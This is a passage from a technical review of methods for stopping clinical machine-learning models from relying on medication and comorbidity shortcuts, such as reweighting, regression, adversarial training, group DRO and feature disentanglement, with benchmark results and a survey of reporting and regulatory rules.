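As with reweighted test data, the results become less precise. The effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², is the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision. Here it falls from 1,000 to about 566 for cases and 424 for controls. With only ten treated controls, each would have a weight of 40.5, and the effective number of controls would be about 60. With none, the formula for their weight would divide by zero. Recruiting 200 treated controls and 800 untreated ones would raise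 the effective number of controls to 640 without increasing the size of the study.

In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) combine these weights with a training penalty that grows as the distribution of the network's internal features differs more between people with and without the confound. They show that the penalty alone gives a biased model. With enough data, the weights alone remove the shortcut, but the results vary widely.

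Their theory assumes that the label and the confound do not cause each other. A prescribed drug violates this assumption because the disease leads to the prescription, and doctors often prescribe more to sicker patients. If treated cases have an average severity of 10 and untreated cases 5, the weights lower the average severity of the cases from 9 to 7.25. This may suit an early-detection model, but it trains the network less on severe disease. The penalty can do more harm because treated and untreated people still differ in severity after weighting. Features that track severity therefore also differ between the two groups, and the penalty pushes the network to discard them.

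### Regressing out the confound

Regression predicts each measurement from the confound and keeps only what is left over:

*X*(corrected) = *X* − *X̂*(*Z*)

With a yes-or-no drug record, this amounts to subtracting the treated group's average from each treated person's measurement, and likewise for untreated people.

Regressing out a drug's effect can remove a real sign of disease. In the drug example, if the disease raises a measurement by 1 unit and the drug does not affect it, treated people still average 0.71 higher because the disease is 71 percentage points more common among them. The regression attributes this difference to the drug and subtracts it. The average difference between cases and controls then shrinks from 1 to about 0.5, even though the measurement was never confounded.

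One solution is to estimate the drug's effect in controls only, then apply the correction to everyone. In this example, treated and untreated controls would have the same average, so the correction would rightly leave the measurement unchanged. *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (2026) describes fitting the regression to healthy people in this way, and warns that simple linear corrections may miss more complicated interactions. For a drug, the method needs controls who take it, and assumes that the drug affects them the same way it affects patients.

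Regression can also introduce the information it is meant to remove. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest to recognise attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech measurements in 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and depression, a common comorbidity, raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86, and regressing out only the depression score raised it to 0.91.

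To find out why, they shuffled each speech measurement between people, which removed any real link with ADHD, and then regressed out the depression score. The AUROC was still 0.84. The regression had added information about depression to the shuffled measurements, and depression scores were strongly related to ADHD in these data. The problem remained when they fitted the regression only to healthy people, with an AUROC of 0.83 for the real measurements and 0.79 for the shuffled ones.

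This can happen, for example, when a measurement is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 in one group and 0.52 in the other. Subtracting each group's average leaves values of −0.50 or 0.50 in the first group and −0.52 or 0.48 in the second. A model that can make fine distinctions can then tell exactly which group each person belongs to. In the ADHD data, the cause seemed to be measurements with unusual distributions, not rounding.

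Hamdan and colleagues saw such leakage in tree-based models and small neural networks, but not in linear models. They recommend comparing performance with and without the correction, and repeating the shuffling test if the correction raises performance. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a smaller rise after removing sex, age and education, and also attributes it to leakage.

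A deep network finds its own features, so researchers usually apply the regression to its internal features or its output. In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) prove that this does not generally remove the bias, because the network has already learned to use the confound. Subtracting the average score of treated people removes the drug's average contribution, but a treated person with a strong drug trace can still score higher than one with a weak trace. The scores can therefore be uncorrelated with the drug record and still partly reflect the drug.

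### Adversarial training

Adversarial training discourages a network from learning the confound in the first place. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the confound from the main network's internal features. The main network learns to predict the disease while making the adversary fail. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the two networks pull the following quantity in opposite directions:

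*L*(disease) + λ corr²(*c*, *ĉ*)

*L*(disease) is the error in predicting the disease, *c* is the true value of the confound, *ĉ* is the adversary's prediction of it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training adjusts the adversary to increase the correlation and the main network to reduce both terms.

A perfect disease detector would fail this test if the adversary were trained on everyone, because disease status helps predict who takes the drug. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the adversary on people with the same label. In their main experiment, they trained a deep network to detect HIV infection from brain scans of 122 patients and 223 controls. The patients were about six years older on average. Because HIV speeds up brain ageing, they trained the adversary only on controls, in whom signs of age reflect normal ageing.

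| | Ordinary network | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, everyone | 71.6% | 74.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, age-matched people | 68.4% | 74.2% |
| Sensitivity, younger age-matched people | 36.3% | 62.7% |
| Correlation between true age and age predicted from the features | 0.95 | 0.12 |

The ordinary network missed most of the younger patients, as expected if it treated a young-looking brain as evidence against HIV. Adversarial training corrected much of this without lowering overall accuracy.

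In another experiment, which predicted sex from the brain scans of 674 adolescents, accuracy depended heavily on whose data were used to train the adversary. The confound was puberty, which was more advanced in the girls. Training the adversary on everyone lowered accuracy in a matched subset from 87.3% to 83.3%, while training it only on boys raised accuracy to 88.5%. The boys covered the full range of pubertal development, but few girls were at an early stage.

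For a drug whose use correlates with disease severity, it would again be better to train the adversary on controls. Signs of severe disease help predict which cases take the drug, so an adversary trained on cases would push the network to discard those signs, which controls don't have. But only 100 controls take the drug in the drug example, and in many datasets none do.

Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that adversarial training can be biased too, but only for the version that makes predictions unrelated to the confound across the whole population. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) argues more broadly, using product reviews as its example, that the right constraint depends on what causes what, and that the data alone may not reveal this. The same argument applies to clinical confounds.

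### Worst-group training

Ordinary training minimises the average error, which can hide complete failure in a small group. The model that detects only the drug is wrong about 15% of people overall, but wrong about every untreated case and every treated control. Worst-group training, usually called group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, minimises the error in whichever group is doing worst:

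min over networks of [max over groups *g* of the average error in *g*]

With four groups defined by diagnosis and treatment, a network can do well only if it recognises untreated cases and also clears treated controls.

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies group DRO to pacemakers, which are a trace of treatment. An automatic search for subgroups in which a model performed badly found one whose members consistently had pacemakers. The researchers suspected that the model was relying on the pacemakers, and used membership of this subgroup as the label for group DRO. This approach could help when a dataset has no treatment records, but the subgroup missed some people with pacemakers, and its members also shared other features.

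Worst-group training may also focus on a group that is hard to classify for reasons unrelated to the drug. Untreated cases often have milder disease, and some may have the wrong diagnosis. Trying to reduce the error in that group can lead a network to stop using helpful signs of severe disease, or to memorise a few mislabelled cases.

### Separating features: the 2026 benchmark

Feature disentanglement splits a network's internal representation into two parts. One part, *z*₁, predicts the disease and the other, *z*₂, predicts the confound. Training minimises

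*L*(disease and confound) + λ *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

where *D* measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. In principle, information about the drug ends up in *z*₂, and doctors use only the prediction from *z*₁.

On three image datasets, Müller and Berens compared three measures of dependence with adversarial training and rebalancing. Distance correlation compares the distances between pairs of examples in *z*₁ with those in *z*₂. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and estimating it requires an additional network. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the distributions of *z*₁ and *z*₂. Rebalancing repeats examples of the rare combinations, which serves the same purpose as the weights above.

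The first task was to distinguish low from high handwritten digits, with line thickness as the confound. The second was to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with sex as the confound. The third was to find drusen, small deposits in the retina, on eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the confound. In each training set, the label and the confound matched in 95% of the images. For example, 95% of the X-rays came from men with fluid or women without it. The hardest test reversed the association, so 95% of the X-rays came from women with fluid or men without it.

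| Method | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans | Accuracy in predicting sex from *z*₁ (X-rays) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Adversarial training and rebalancing | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
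| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 60% |

*The middle columns give the AUROC for the main task with the association reversed. In the last column, 50% is chance. Adversarial training uses a single representation that is not split into two parts.*

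Rebalancing alone produced most of the improvement. On the X-rays, it raised the AUROC from 0.46 to 0.84, and no other method did significantly better. Adding distance correlation helped more clearly on the eye scans and left less information about sex in the X-ray features. Mutual information without rebalancing worked about as well, but took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with three for distance correlation with rebalancing.

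Distance correlation alone did little for the X-rays, probably because it conflicted with accurate prediction. If the disease and the confound are related in the data, two parts that predict them accurately must also be related. The network can make those parts independent only by predicting the disease, the confound or both less accurately. Rebalancing removes this conflict, which fits the finding by Makar and colleagues that a penalty without weights gives a biased model. If use of a drug rose with disease severity, the conflict would return, because the part that predicts drug use would also contain signs of severe disease.

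The benefits of correction also depended on how strongly the confound was associated with the label. For the digits, correction barely helped until at least 85% of the images with the confound also had the label. For the eye scans, the threshold was around 90%, but for the X-rays, some methods helped at 70 to 85%. In the drug example, 89% of treated people have the disease, so correction might help a great deal or hardly at all.

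None of these confounds was a drug or a comorbidity, and the experimenters knew every image's true value. Müller and Berens also warn that a network may switch to another shortcut when it can no longer use the first. For example, a depression network that can no longer use the effects of SSRIs might rely on those of benzodiazepines instead.

### Tests on physiological recordings

The few tests of these methods on brain and heart recordings have mostly addressed other problems. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Inference-Based Sleep Stage Scoring under Cluster-level Unobserved Confounding*, reweighted 30-second segments of sleep EEG to reduce the influence of differences between people and devices. They took one EEG measurement at a time and weighted the segments so that it was uncorrelated with the others and its high and low values counted equally within each person. They report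 that simple classifiers trained this way still performed well on new kinds of data.

This balancing can reduce a drug's influence even if nobody recorded that the person took it, since a drug that shifts the measurement all night can no longer give a person mostly high values. But it relies on each person passing through several sleep stages in a night. A person either has Parkinson's or doesn't, so the method cannot compare segments with and without the disease in the same person.

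*CPR* (2025) separates disease features from background noise in the ECG to protect a network against small, deliberate distortions of the signal. This separation would probably not remove drug effects. Digoxin, for example, changes the shape of the heartbeat itself, so its effect would most likely be grouped with the disease features.

The targeted removal in *PhysioTRACE* dealt with recording differences, not drug effects, so published results do not show which method, if any, would best remove the effects of a real drug from an EEG or ECG network. Reweighting is a reasonable first choice because it is simple, it did well in the image benchmark, and its extreme weights clearly reveal a lack of overlap.

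### Giving the model the medication list

Giving a network the patient's medication list can help. For example, a slow alpha rhythm is weaker evidence of dementia in someone who takes a sodium channel blocker. A network with the drug as an input could learn to allow for this, but only if the training data included people with and without dementia on that drug.

But the list also makes the shortcut easier to use, because the network can read levodopa from the list instead of having to detect it in the recording. In the drug example, a person with an uninformative recording would have an 89% predicted chance of disease with the drug on the list and 18% without it.

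Pfeuffer and colleagues propose a way to use the list in training without letting it determine the prediction. They fit a model with separate terms for the recording and the confound:

E[*Y* | *X*, *Z*] = β₀ + *f*(*X*) + *g*(*Z*)

If the second term accounts for the drug, there is less benefit in the first term doing so too. To make a prediction for a new person, the method keeps the recording fixed, calculates the prediction for each possible value of *Z* and averages the results, weighted by how common each value is. In the drug example, the person with the uninformative recording would receive 0.45 × 89% + 0.55 × 18%, or 50%, whatever their list contained.

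They tested this on brain scans from the UK Biobank, with heavy drinking as the label. When they selected the training data so that heavy drinking was artificially linked to age, an ordinary deep network's AUROC on age-balanced test data fell from about 0.70 to 0.62. Including age as a separate term recovered most of the loss, but only when they trained the network's features on one group of people and fitted the final layer, with the two terms, on another.

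A drug would be harder to adjust for than age. In the simulations, estimation failed when the image contained a perfect copy of the confound, because the model could assign the effect to either term. A drug that could be identified perfectly from the input would cause the same problem. Medication lists often contain errors, and errors in the recorded confound leave some bias however large the dataset is. The model also adds the two terms, so it cannot learn that the same slow rhythm means different things in people taking different drugs.

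If a drug tracks severity, the second term can also absorb part of the disease's effect. A baseline trained only on the confounds, along with stratified results, would help show how much the recording itself contributes.

### Restrictions, warnings and monitoring

A developer who cannot remove a shortcut can restrict the model's use. For example, a network tested only on untreated adults could be limited to people who have not started treatment. The software could then use the medication list to determine whether to give a result, but not to calculate the score.

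Warnings should name the drugs and comorbidities for which the developer has no adequate results. "Not tested in people taking digoxin" is more useful to a cardiologist than a general statement that performance may vary. However, some restrictions would exclude most of the people a model was built for. In the study of depression and heart rate during sleep, for example, about 80% of the patients took a psychotropic drug.

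Changes in prescribing can affect a model's performance even if the model stays the same. If the share of cases taking the drug in the example fell from 80% to 50%, the drug-only model's sensitivity would fall by the same amount, and its AUROC would drop from 0.85 to 0.70. If doctors instead began prescribing the drug for another common illness, so that 30% of controls took it, the false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to 30%.

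Hospitals can look for signs that a model relies on medication before they have confirmed diagnoses. They can track how many patients take each relevant drug and how often the model flags patients who do and don't take it. A sudden change in these figures would be a reason to repeat the stratified evaluation, but it would not prove that the model uses the drug, because the type of patient may also have changed. Hospitals should also repeat the evaluation when a new drug for the target condition is introduced.

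### Reporting standards and device rules

Reporting standards already cover some of the necessary information. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, includes items on any relevant treatments participants received, how the study handled those treatments, and performance in key subgroups, which the researchers choose. STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, includes items on how severe the disease was in participants who had it and which other diagnoses the remaining participants had. Neither specifically requires separate results for treated and untreated people.

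The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices that use AI, published principles for good machine-learning practice with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021. Under these principles, testing should consider important subgroups and potential confounding factors, which could include medication and comorbidity. The principles are not binding and do not specify which drugs a developer should test.

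The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to state a device's intended patients, contraindications and any necessary warnings in its instructions, and to monitor the device after sale. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including data that sufficiently represent the intended users' patients and an examination of possible biases. A manufacturer could reasonably treat a drug shortcut as such a bias, but the law does not set a minimum number of treated controls or prescribe a test for drug shortcuts.
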